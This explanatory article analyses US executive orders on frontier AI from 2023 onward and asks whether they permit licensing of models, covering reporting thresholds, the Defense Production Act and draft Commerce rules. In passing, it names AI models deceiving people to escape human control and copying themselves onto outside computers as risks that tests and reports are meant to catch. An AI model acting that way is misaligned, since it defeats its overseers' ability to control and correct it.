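# United States executive orders on frontier AI since 2023, and whether they rule out licensing of AI models

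## What an executive order can do, and what counts as licensing an AI model

An executive order is a signed, numbered directive from the president to federal agencies. It has force only within powers that the Constitution or a statute already grants. Since October 2023, Presidents Joe Biden and Donald Trump have used executive orders to set how far the government may see, test or delay frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under section 3(c), nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing of new AI models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department required an export license for two models made by the AI company Anthropic,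 which took them offline worldwide. Whether the two acts contradict each other depends on what an executive order can legally do and what counts as "licensing".

What counts as a "frontier" model changes as models improve, and the two presidents drew the line in different places. Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (October 2023), covered "dual-use foundation models". Such a model is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and works across a wide range of contexts. It also performs well, or would after easy modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons or automating cyberattacks. A model still met the definition if its developer had added safeguards. Under Trump's 2026 order, the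 Director of the National Security Agency sets the threshold using classified tests of cyber capability. A model that was dangerous in biology and mediocre at hacking could therefore meet Biden's definition but not Trump's.

### Five legal instruments

A statute must pass both houses of Congress and then either be signed by the president or survive a veto by a two-thirds vote in each house. It binds everyone it covers, including companies and officials, until Congress repeals it or a court finds it unconstitutional. Even a statute that gives power to the president can be unconstitutional. Congress once let the president cancel single provisions of a bill he had signed. Bill Clinton used the power, and the Supreme Court struck it down in 1998. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a primer from the research service of Congress, uses the case to show the limit of what Congress can delegate.

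Congress seldom writes the technical detail of regulation. Instead, it gives an agency the power to make rules. A valid rule binds the public "to the same extent as a congressional statute", according to a 1987 appeals court decision quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026). To make a rule, the agency has to follow the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies act, which sets out a process called notice-and-comment rulemaking. The agency publishes the proposed rule and the legal authority for it, takes public comments (typically for at least 30 days), considers them, and publishes a final rule with its reasons. The rule can usually take effect no sooner than 30 days after that. There are exceptions, and two are especially relevant to a technology with military uses. An agency may skip the procedure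 for a military or foreign affairs function, or where the full process would be impracticable or contrary to the public interest.

Anyone whom a final rule injures can normally sue. The court may throw the rule out if the agency acted arbitrarily, exceeded its statute, violated a constitutional right or skipped a required step. Harvard EELP's *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025), a memo from the law school's environmental and energy program, explains that an action is final once the agency has finished deciding and rights or obligations follow from the decision. A proposed rule is not final because it imposes no obligations, so a company that dislikes it can only submit a comment.

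An agency must generally repeal a final rule by the same procedure it used to issue it, so repealing a rule takes about as much work as making it. Courts have typically held that suspending a published rule's effective date or compliance deadlines also requires rulemaking, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules*, so a new administration usually can't just pause a rule while it works on the repeal. The Congressional Review Act gives Congress a fast-track procedure for a joint resolution that overturns a rule.

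An executive order needs almost none of this. The normal process dates from an order that John F. Kennedy signed in 1962. The draft goes through the White House budget office, the Attorney General checks its form and legality, the Office of the Federal Register looks for clerical errors, and the president signs it. The public gets no chance to comment. Richards points out that presidents have issued significant orders without following these steps, and that Kennedy's order attaches no consequence to skipping them. The law requires most orders to be published, but not those that bind only federal agencies and their staff. A president can also issue the same instruction as a memorandum, with the same legal effect.

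An executive order ordinarily binds only federal agencies, and it may not bind all of them. Executive Order 14110, for example, defined "agency" to exclude independent regulatory agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission. An order affects private companies only when an agency acts on it using its own legal authority.

An executive order can, however, give orders to companies directly when a statute lets the president do so. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, set out this position in *Preemptive Effect of Defense Production Act Order on State Law* (2026). The Department of Energy had asked about Sable Offshore, an oil company that blamed California's laws for keeping its pipeline shut. The office concluded that an order to Sable under the Defense Production Act, the 1950 statute on industrial capacity for national defense, could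 override those state laws. It added that the government can enforce such an order against private parties. Because the office advises the president, one expects it to read his powers generously, but its opinion still requires the order to rest on a statute or a constitutional power. It also quotes a Supreme Court decision under which an agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress gives it some.

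People who challenge an executive order in court usually sue the officials who carry it out, because the Supreme Court held in 1992 that courts cannot review the president's own actions under the Administrative Procedure Act. The challengers argue that the officials' actions conflict with a statute or the Constitution.

A president can revoke an earlier executive order by issuing a new one. In 1992 George H. W. Bush required most federal contractors to post a notice that workers could not be forced to join a union. Bill Clinton revoked that order, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's, and Barack Obama revoked George W. Bush's, each within a month of taking office. Congress can also override an order that rests on power Congress delegated, but not one that rests on a power the Constitution gives to the president alone. Revoking an order does not repeal final rules that agencies have already made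 under it. Those rules stay in force until the agency repeals them through its own procedure, so a president's AI policy is more durable where agencies have put it into final rules.

An agency can also bind a single company by letter. In export control, the Commerce Department can send an "is-informed" letter telling a company that it needs a license before it exports a particular product. Of the instruments that bind a company, this letter is the fastest and the least open to court review. It uses an existing power under statute and published regulations, requires no public notice or comment, and can be withdrawn as quickly as it was sent. A company could ordinarily challenge a final decision like this under the Administrative Procedure Act, but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export control decisions from most of that law, including its provisions on court review. The company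 is left with constitutional claims and the argument, which is hard to win, that the department acted entirely outside its statute.

A voluntary agreement between the government and a company can bind only those who sign it, and many such agreements contain no promise that a court would enforce. It requires no particular procedure, and either side can withdraw. Its practical force depends on what else the government could do to a company that declined, such as withholding contracts or sending a letter of the kind just described.

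### The steel seizure case and the limit on presidential power

Almost every dispute over an executive order comes back to *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running, hours before a nationwide steel strike was due to begin. The companies obeyed under protest and sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against Truman on June 2.

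Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that the president's power to issue the order had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. No statute authorized the seizure. Two statutes allowed the government to take property under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met those conditions, and it described the procedure in one of the statutes, the Defense Production Act, as too cumbersome for the crisis. Congress had also considered seizure as a way of handling strikes in 1947 and rejected it. Turning to the Constitution, Black held that the president's command of the armed forces does not extend to taking over private businesses at home to prevent a strike, and that his duty to see the laws faithfully executed does not include a power to make them. In Black's view, Truman had made law by writing a policy of his own and directing an official to carry it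 out.

Later courts have relied less on Black than on a concurring opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, which sorts presidential acts by where Congress stands:

1. Congress has authorized the act, expressly or by implication. The president's power is at its maximum, because it combines his own authority with everything Congress can delegate. A challenger carries a heavy burden.
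2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. The president can rely only on his own authority, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight" where the two branches may both have a claim. He thought that events would decide such cases more often than legal theory.
3. The act goes against what Congress has said or implied. Power is then "at its lowest ebb", and the president wins only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond the reach of Congress.

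Jackson classed the steel seizure as an act against the will of Congress and concluded that the order could not stand. The government conceded that no statute authorized the seizure. Congress had not left the question open either, because three sets of statutory provisions already dealt with taking private property, and Truman had used none of them. Jackson called his grouping "somewhat over-simplified", and in 1981 the Supreme Court agreed that cases fall along a spectrum between explicit permission and explicit prohibition.

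Two 2018 decisions that Richards describes show how much an executive order's legality depends on what Congress has written into law. In *Trump v. Hawaii*, the Supreme Court upheld Trump's suspension of entry for people from certain countries, because immigration law allowed the president to suspend the entry of "any class of aliens" for as long as he thought necessary. In *San Francisco v. Trump*, a federal appeals court struck down his order to withhold federal grants from cities that limited their cooperation with immigration enforcement, because spending belongs to Congress and Congress had not delegated the power to add that condition. Richards adds that a president has more leeway in national security and foreign affairs than in purely domestic matters. Frontier AI models are hard to place in either category, since most of their users are civilians but the government's interest in them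 is largely about weapons and cyberattacks.

If Congress doesn't object to a presidential practice, that can support the president's authority to continue it, but this support builds slowly. The best precedent is a 1915 case in which the Supreme Court allowed the president to reserve public land without a specific statute. The Court counted at least 252 earlier orders of the same kind, to which Congress had never objected. Three years of orders on AI are much weaker evidence that Congress has accepted a practice.

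If a president ordered AI developers to get a federal permit before releasing any model, government lawyers would have to find a statute that grants this power, or argue that the Constitution itself lets a president forbid private companies in the United States from publishing software. *Youngstown* makes the constitutional argument look very weak. The strength of the statutory argument would depend on the statute. The permit requirement would also have to satisfy the First Amendment and the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic and political significance.

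### The closing clauses

Most modern executive orders have a few standard sentences near the end. Executive Order 14409 has them in section 5, in the usual form.

Under the opening clause, nothing in the order shall "impair or otherwise affect" the authority that the law grants to a department or agency. An executive order cannot repeal a statute in any case, but the clause also blocks the argument that the president meant to narrow what agencies may do under their statutes. An agency that could require a license for something before the order was signed can still do so afterward. A president can instruct an agency not to use a power, and sometimes does, but an order with this clause should be read as giving that instruction only if its wording is clear.

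The next sentence requires agencies to implement the order "consistent with applicable law" and within available funds. Lawyers call this a savings clause, and its value in court is disputed. The same wording carried some weight in *Trump v. American Federation of Government Employees*, a Supreme Court case about an order that had agencies plan reorganizations and staff cuts. A district court had blocked that order, and the justices lifted the block in July 2025. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with them. In a passage quoted in JURIST's *US Supreme Court stays injunction blocking Trump’s federal agency reorganization*, she wrote that a president cannot restructure agencies against the mandates of Congress, but noted that this order directed planning "consistent with applicable law". The plans were not yet before the Court, and she left their legality to the district court.

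Judges in California have given the savings clause less weight. The 2017 order on grants to cities and the later Executive Order 14159 both contained similar words. In a ruling that FindLaw reproduces, a federal district court found that both orders plainly commanded action and that neither order's savings clause shielded it from review. The two lines of cases can be reconciled. The clause tends to delay a legal challenge until an agency acts if the order only sets planning in motion, but it does not save an order that commands a specific unlawful act.

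Under the remaining clause, the order creates no right that a party could enforce against the United States. A company harmed because an agency ignored part of an executive order cannot sue on the basis of the order itself, though it can still sue under a statute or the Constitution. Any assurance in an executive order therefore gives companies limited protection, because they depend on the president to hold agencies to it.

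### What makes a requirement a license

The dictionary of federal administrative law is of little help with the word. The Administrative Procedure Act defines a license so broadly that it takes in permits, certificates, registrations and any "other form of permission". The definition serves its purpose there, which is to decide which procedures an agency must follow, but it would turn a good deal of ordinary paperwork into licensing. People who argue over whether the government should license AI models mean something narrower. Four features capture it:

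- The activity is forbidden by default.
- There are criteria for getting permission.
- An official body decides whether the applicant meets them.
- Anyone who goes ahead without permission faces a penalty.

The Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) approval of new drugs has all four. Before the 2026 order, some Trump administration officials publicly likened the oversight they had in mind to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Federal law bars a company from shipping a new drug across state lines until the FDA has approved it. The company has to show that the drug is safe, and must use well-controlled studies to show that it works. FDA staff review the evidence, and the agency approves or refuses. A company that sells the drug without approval commits a crime, and the government can have the goods seized. Because the approval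 attaches to one product, it is also an example of preclearance, a required government approval of one particular release before it happens. A license can be wider and cover a whole firm or a line of business.

The prohibition is the most important element, because while it is in place, a delayed decision has the same effect as a refusal. Without stated criteria, applicants cannot know what to prepare, and courts have little basis for reviewing a refusal. A scheme with a ban and an official decision but no stated criteria is still a permission system, though a more arbitrary one.

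Drug manufacturers are also subject to several weaker requirements. For example, they must register their plants with the FDA every year. The agency learns who makes what and where, and a firm that fails to register breaks the law, but the agency does not judge the plant's merits before accepting the form. A registration requirement becomes a licensing requirement when the agency can refuse a registration on the merits.

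A company under a reporting duty can continue the activity it reports on. A drug company that learns of a serious and unexpected side effect, for example, has 15 days to tell the FDA and can keep selling the drug in the meantime. The report may lead the FDA to act, but the agency needs some other power to do so.

Dietary supplements are the better example of voluntary testing, because they can be sold in the United States without FDA approval. A maker can submit its products to US Pharmacopeia, a nonprofit that sets quality standards, and print the organization's mark on the label if they pass. Products that fail or are never submitted can still be sold.

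Liability applies after harm occurs. A patient harmed by a drug can sue the manufacturer, and the prospect of damages gives the company a reason to be careful beforehand. Liability doesn't require an official's approval, and a company that causes no harm pays no damages.

Some cases fall in between and are harder to classify, such as large company mergers. The parties must notify the federal competition authorities and then wait, usually 30 days, before closing the deal, or they face a fine. The authorities can extend the wait by asking for more documents. This is a temporary ban, but the parties don't need approval. They may go ahead if the waiting period ends without a response, and an agency that wants to block the deal permanently has to persuade a court. Most lawyers would not call this licensing, but a company that has to wait may find the difference small, particularly if the agency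 can keep restarting the waiting period.

| Instrument | Forbidden by default? | Criteria for permission? | Official decision needed? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| License (new drugs) | Yes | Yes | Yes | For acting without approval |
| Notice and waiting period (mergers) | For a limited time | No | No, silence is enough | For acting too early |
| Registration (drug plants) | Only until the firm files | No | No | For failing to file |
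| Reporting (side effects) | No | No | No | For failing to report |
| Voluntary testing (supplements) | No | No, only standards for a quality mark | No | None |
| Liability (injured patients) | No | No | No | Damages, if harm follows |

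## 2023: calls for a licensing agency and Biden's Executive Order 14110

On May 16, 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a Senate subcommittee to regulate his industry. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), he recommended "licensing or registration requirements" for anyone developing or releasing AI models above a certain level of capability. Under questioning, he chose licensing, the stricter of the two. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) records him proposing a new agency that would license the most capable AI efforts and could revoke those licenses. He also proposed that models pass specific tests before release, such as whether they could copy themselves onto outside computers, and that independent experts audit the results.

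Several senators liked the idea. Lindsey Graham, a Republican, compared AI models to nuclear power plants, which nobody can build without a federal license. The law firm Pillsbury listed Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker, all Democrats, among the other Senate supporters of a federal AI agency. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, preferred an approach based on the Food and Drug Administration's. Under his approach, a developer would argue that its product's benefits outweighed its harms, outside scientists would check the argument, and a monitoring agency could recall the product later.

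Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed. She wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, such as its use in elections, and leave enforcement to existing agencies, though she conceded that some AI tools might need a license. Senator Mazie Hirono couldn't picture a licensing scheme for a technology with so many uses. Altman replied that he wanted licensing for models approaching artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people), not for what models could do at the time.

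Any such law must define which models it covers. Altman told Senator Jon Ossoff that the easiest way would be to set a threshold for the amount of computation used in training, and that the threshold would have to change as algorithms improved. He preferred to define dangerous capabilities directly, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents, but thought this would be harder. Biden's order later used both approaches.

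In September 2023, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, published an outline for a bill, the *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023, in the AGORA archive of AI policy documents). It would require companies that build sophisticated general-purpose models, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, to register with an independent oversight body. To get a license, a company would need programs for managing risk, testing before deployment, governing data and reporting incidents. The body could audit applicants.

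The two senators gave GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model, as an example of what their scheme would cover, so it would have applied to a model already on the market. The scheme would have licensed companies, whereas Altman had described tests for each model, so a licensed company could presumably have released new models without separate approval. The outline also called for export controls to keep advanced models from China, Russia and other adversaries. Blumenthal hoped to present legislation by the end of the year, according to the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*, but Congress did not enact the framework.

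Opponents argued that licensing would protect the companies already ahead. OpenAI had spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, and a startup might run out of money during a wait that long. Regulators also tend to depend on the industry for expertise, so they may come to favor the firms they oversee. Blumenthal and Hawley proposed strict conflict-of-interest rules for the oversight body's staff. Those rules might limit favoritism, but they wouldn't make applying cheaper for a small company.

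Licensing is also hard to combine with open models, whose developers publish the weights, or parameters, so that anyone can run and modify them. An agency that withdrew the license could not get the weights back. If a license required the developer to monitor users or keep safeguards in place, it would in effect ban open release. Altman said he didn't want to stop the open-source community, but the exemption he described was for less capable models, so open developers would have lost it as soon as they caught up with the frontier.

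By May 2025, Altman had moved away from this position and was asking the Senate for regulation that "does not slow us down". Fortune (2025) contrasted this with his earlier call for a licensing agency.

### The voluntary commitments of July 2023

While Congress debated, the White House asked companies for promises. On July 21, 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to have their own staff and outside experts test new models before release for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. They also promised to protect unreleased weights from theft, share information about risks with each other and with governments, publish reports on their models' abilities and limits, and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. In March 2024, Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Congress that she considered the work on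 marking content the most notable progress so far (House Oversight Committee, *White House Overreach on AI*, 2024).

Most of the commitments applied only to models more powerful than those already on the market. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulation covered the same issues. No company needed the government's consent to release a model. The document set no penalty for breaking a commitment, although the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives consumers about its practices.

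### What Executive Order 14110 required

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, told the House hearing that the order was 88 times as long as the median executive order and called for 136 reports, plans and other products. Most of the order concerned how agencies should do their own work. Its provisions on frontier models are in section 4.

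They apply to dual-use foundation models, which are large general models that could pose serious security risks. The definition in the Federal Register gives weapons, cyberattacks, and escaping human control by deceiving people as examples, so a model with some other serious danger could also qualify.

Under section 4.2, the Secretary of Commerce had 90 days to require reports from companies that were developing such a model or had shown an intent to develop one. The companies had to keep the government informed about:

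- their current and planned training, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they secured them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a system fail or misbehave, and what the company had done to reduce the dangers

The order gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, 270 days to write guidelines for red-teaming. Until then, a company had to report the results of any tests it had run on four subjects: biological weapons, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, using software tools to influence events, and self-replication. The list closely follows the July commitments. A company that had run none of these tests had no results to report. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told the House hearing that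 developers had to submit to government-run red-teaming, but section 4.2 contains no such requirement.

NIST doesn't regulate companies, and developers could ignore its advice on how to build a model. But the red-teaming guidelines had more force than most NIST documents, because the order tied the content of the mandatory reports to them. NIST also had to write a guide to managing the risks of generative AI and start work on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities. The Department of Energy had to build tools for testing whether models could help with nuclear, biological or chemical threats. The order went further for critical infrastructure, where it told agencies to take steps toward making safety guidelines mandatory for owners and operators, though not for model developers as such.

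The order separately required reports on computing clusters, the groups of linked machines that train models. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough cluster had to report its location and total computing power, even if they did not plan to train a frontier model on it.

Biden used another statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, to cover foreign customers of American cloud companies. The act lets the president restrict dealings with foreigners during a declared national emergency. He told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud providers to report when a foreign customer trained a large model with potential for malicious hacking, and to identify the customer. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would also have to verify their customers' identities and keep records of their names, payment sources and internet addresses.

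Under the proposed rules, a cloud provider would have to cut off a foreign reseller that did not report these training runs. This part of section 4.2 comes closest to licensing, because it would forbid a business activity until the reseller met a condition. But the reseller would only have to file a report, which no official had to approve. Cloud companies also had no obligations under these provisions until the Commerce Department completed a rulemaking.

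### The thresholds

The order left the Commerce Department to decide which models and clusters were large enough to report. In the meantime it set three thresholds:

- 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) to train a model
- 10^23 operations to train a model mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA
- a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for a cluster in a single data center, with connections faster than 100 gigabits per second

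At full speed, a cluster exactly at the threshold would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. Real training runs are slower because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. At 40% of peak speed, a realistic rate for a large run, the same cluster would need about 29 days. The owner of a cluster half as large would not have to report it, but a developer could still use it to train a reportable model in about 58 days.

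This gap mattered more for the cloud provisions, whose interim test required both a training run above 10^26 operations and a cluster above the threshold. A foreign customer willing to train for two months on the smaller cluster would not have met the test, at least until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition.

Biological models needed far less hardware. The threshold cluster could perform 10^23 operations in about 17 minutes at full speed, and a cluster one-hundredth the size could do it in about three days at 40% of full speed. So the government could learn about a biological model whose developer had far too little computing power to build a leading chatbot.

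The cluster threshold is ambiguous because the order did not specify which measure of chip speed to use. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* quotes Nvidia's figure of 1,979 trillion operations per second for the H100, the main AI training chip of the time. At that speed, about 50,000 chips reach the threshold. But Nvidia's figure assumes a technique that skips some of the calculations. Without it, the chip is about half as fast, and reaching the threshold takes about 100,000 chips. The owner of 70,000 chips would therefore have had a reporting duty only under the higher speed figure.

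The training threshold was higher than the computation used to train any model on the market. At the White House briefing, an official said that it should not cover existing models but would probably cover the next generation, according to an account quoted by Morrison Foerster. The table compares the threshold with estimates of the computation used to train four models. The GPT-3 figure comes from OpenAI's paper on the model and the Llama figure from Meta. The other two come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks training computation, because OpenAI and xAI have not published figures for those models.

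| Model | Release | Training operations | Share of the 10^26 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 0.3% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | about 2 × 10^25 | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38% |
| Grok-3 (xAI) | February 2025 | about 4.6 × 10^26 | 460% |

Epoch AI's estimates are uncertain, but an error of a factor of two would not put either model on the other side of the threshold. Llama 3.1 was one of the most capable open models of 2024, so for at least the order's first year, open developers could train highly capable models without reaching the threshold. Trump revoked the order four weeks before xAI released Grok-3. If the order had stayed in force, xAI would have had to report on the model long before release, because the reporting duty began when a developer planned the training.

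Nobody had shown that models become dangerous at 10^26 operations. California legislators used the same threshold in a 2024 bill. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) describe the bill's threshold as a rough proxy for the generation after GPT-4, and argue that it has become a poor one. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which improves its answers by using more computation after the user asks a question. A training threshold does not count that computation. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate the largest developers as companies, for example based on how much they spend on AI research.

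A fixed number also gives companies a reason to stay just under it. Morrison Foerster expected some to do this, as Nvidia had when it designed chips to fall below an export control threshold. The Commerce Department could have updated the number, but it would have had to keep up with changes in how companies train models.

### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

Section 4.2 required companies to start reporting before a model existed, but it gave the government no power to block a model's training or release. A company could train a model above the threshold, report alarming test results and release it the next day without violating the order. It would break the law only by failing to report, since the Defense Production Act makes it a crime to willfully withhold information that the government requires under the act.

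Even so, Huddleston warned the House hearing that innovators would have to seek permission from the government, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said the order treated AI services as guilty until proven innocent. Neither description fits section 4.2. A better version of their concern is that officials would have learned from the reports who was training which models and where, which a licensing agency would need to know.

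The legal dispute was about whether the Defense Production Act let Biden demand even the reports. The act's best-known powers let the president put government orders ahead of a company's other orders and pay to expand the supply of critical goods. Lawfare notes that Biden relied instead on Title VII, which lets the government gather information. That title lets the president require reports needed to administer the act, and it mentions studies of whether American industry can support the national defense.

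Chilson gave the House hearing three reasons why this was not enough. First, the United States led the world in AI, so there was no threat to supply for the act to address. Second, collecting test results would not increase production. Third, Congress was considering 28 bills on AI, and the president could not use an old statute to bypass them.

Twenty state attorneys general made a similar argument in a letter to the Commerce Department. The office of the Utah Attorney General, who led the group, said that Biden could not bypass Congress to regulate AI. According to Nancy Mace, the Republican who chaired the House hearing, the attorneys general argued that the act lets the government promote production, not act as gatekeeper for a new technology. Fox News reported that they also feared officials would use their control for political ends, such as censoring AI responses in the name of fighting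 disinformation. Mace added that the act was for temporary emergencies and AI was not going away, so the new power had no natural end.

Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, complained that Biden was inconsistent because he had not used the act to speed up environmental permits for semiconductor production (Axios, 2023). This is a fair political criticism, but a president does not lose a statutory power by not using it elsewhere.

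The administration replied that the threat AI posed to national security justified using the act, according to AllSides' *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024). The statute gives this reply some support, because Morrison Foerster notes that it defines national defense to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, both of which an AI system capable of cyberattacks could affect. The order's stated purpose was to ensure the continuous availability of "safe, reliable, and effective AI", which presents safety as part of ensuring supply.

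The information power also weakens Chilson's first two reasons. The government can study an industry to find out whether it has a supply problem without first proving a shortage, and a study does not have to produce anything. On this view, requiring reports on clusters, planned training and the security of weights looks like an ordinary study of industrial capacity. Requiring red-team results is harder to defend, because whether a model can replicate itself has little bearing on whether American industry can supply the military, and a permanent duty to report such results looks more like safety regulation than a study. The administration would probably have had a good chance of defending the first group of reports in court, but a weaker case for the test results.

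Democrats at the hearing defended Biden on political grounds. Gerald Connolly of Virginia said that Congress had passed only 31 laws, half of them naming post offices, and that its failure to act on AI had left a vacuum the president had to fill. Turner Lee agreed that Biden had used the act because Congress had not legislated. But under the steel seizure case, Congress's failure to act does not give the president power. The pending bills don't show that Biden lacked the power either, because a bill that Congress has not passed cannot take away a power that an existing statute grants.

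Critics also worried that the Commerce Department might fail to protect the reports it collected, which could harm national security even if the reporting system was lawful. Mace cited a warning by John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution that a government list of large computing clusters could become a target list for foreign spies and hackers. She noted that hackers had broken into the Commerce Secretary's email account the year before.

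No court ruled on the dispute. The Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring regular reports in September 2024, but Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department finalized it. Lawfare argues that Biden's use of the act makes it harder for a company to claim that the act doesn't cover AI at all. But demanding information is much milder than ordering a company to supply or change a product, and a president would need to justify such an order separately.

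## 2024 to January 2025: draft reporting rules and an export license for model weights

Executive Order 14110 gave the Commerce Department until late January 2024 to make frontier developers report on their models. The department met the deadline with a survey instead of a rule. On January 26, its Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls and studies the industries that supply the military, sent the survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. The order became binding on those companies when they received the survey, which was mandatory under the Defense Production Act. The Act lets the president collect information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise".

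### The proposed reporting rule

A survey reaches only the companies that officials already know about. The bureau's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), published in the Federal Register on September 11, 2024, proposed a standing duty to report. The proposal would have added a section to the bureau's existing regulations on industrial surveys. It relied on the Defense Production Act's power to collect information, which Barack Obama had delegated to the department in 2012.

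Critics had already objected that the act was about supply, not safety. The bureau answered by treating frontier models as supplies the defense industry would need. Makers of aircraft, missile launchers and satellites already used AI, and they would have to build frontier models into their products to keep up with foreign rivals. Officials therefore needed to know how many American companies could develop such models. They needed test results because an unreliable model could cause fatal accidents in military equipment, and cybersecurity details because an enemy might disable or manipulate a model. They also needed to know about dangerous capabilities to decide whether to invest in defenses against adversaries who used the models to develop weapons.

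The argument about adversaries is the weakest, because it would also let the government demand safety data from the many other industries whose products adversaries could misuse.

The reporting duty would have applied to American companies, including their foreign branches, and to individuals in the United States. They would have had to report if they used more than 10^26 operations to train any AI model, or if they acquired or built a computing cluster above the order's speed threshold. The bureau planned a separate survey for biological models. It also chose a method of measuring a cluster's speed that puts the threshold at about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

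Reporting would have worked as follows:

1. Every quarter, on a fixed date, the company emails the bureau a list of the covered activities it plans for the next six months.
2. The bureau sends questions, and the company has 30 days to answer them.
3. If the answers are incomplete, the company has 14 days to resubmit them. It has seven days to answer any follow-up questions.
4. A company that stops these activities confirms this every quarter for seven quarters, after which it can stop filing.

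A company that decided in March to start a training run in September would have had to notify the bureau by April 15. If it decided in May and started in June, the bureau might not have learned of the run until July 15, after training had begun.

The questions had to cover at least the subjects listed in the order, and that list included a catch-all for other information about safety, reliability or national security risks. Officials could therefore have asked about almost anything relevant to a model's safety, but the proposal gave them no power to delay training or release while they reviewed the answers.

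The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms. It estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours per company if there were 15. The Defense Production Act already required officials to keep the companies' answers confidential unless the president decided that secrecy would harm national defense. Critics had worried more that the answers would be stolen than that officials would disclose them. The bureau acknowledged that the information was extremely sensitive and asked for advice on how to collect and store it, but its draft had companies send their quarterly notices by email.

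The public had 30 days to comment. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) objected to the computing thresholds on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. In *Request for Comment on BIS Rule*, Chaudhry (2024) asked for a stronger rule on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. He wanted broader quarterly reports on red-teaming and safety practices, a confidential channel for workers at AI companies, and a registry of chips to track large concentrations of computing hardware. The registry could have helped officials find clusters that their owners had failed to report.

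The department had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, and it does not appear to have finalized or formally withdrawn it since. The proposal was not binding, so the department had little reason to withdraw it. The revocation ended the instruction to collect reports but did not affect the power to collect them under the Defense Production Act. While the act remains in force, a president can have the bureau send another survey without waiting for a rule.

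### The proposal on foreign cloud customers

On January 19, 2021, Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told the Commerce Department to propose rules for identifying foreign customers of American cloud companies, to prevent the use of their services for cyberattacks. Biden's order added the reports on foreign training runs. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security combined the two in a draft rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, published in January 2024.

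The draft would have required cloud providers and their foreign resellers to run customer identification programs, similar to banks' checks on new clients. The department could also have imposed "special measures" to restrict malicious foreign actors' access, which would have let officials cut off particular customers. Other foreigners would not have needed government permission to rent computing power.

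ITIF, a technology policy think tank, supported the goal but not the method in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024). It argued that collecting and sharing customers' details would create new privacy risks, make American cloud companies less competitive and still fail to stop the attackers. The last objection has some merit, since a competent hacker can use a false identity or a foreign cloud company. Identity checks would probably work better against a large training run, which costs too much and lasts too long to hide easily behind a stolen credit card.

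The comment period closed on April 29, 2024. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) still listed the draft as a proposal in March 2025, and the department does not appear to have finalized it since. The revocation of Biden's order left Trump's in place, so a presidential order still calls for the identity checks, but no binding rule requires them.

### Testing by agreement

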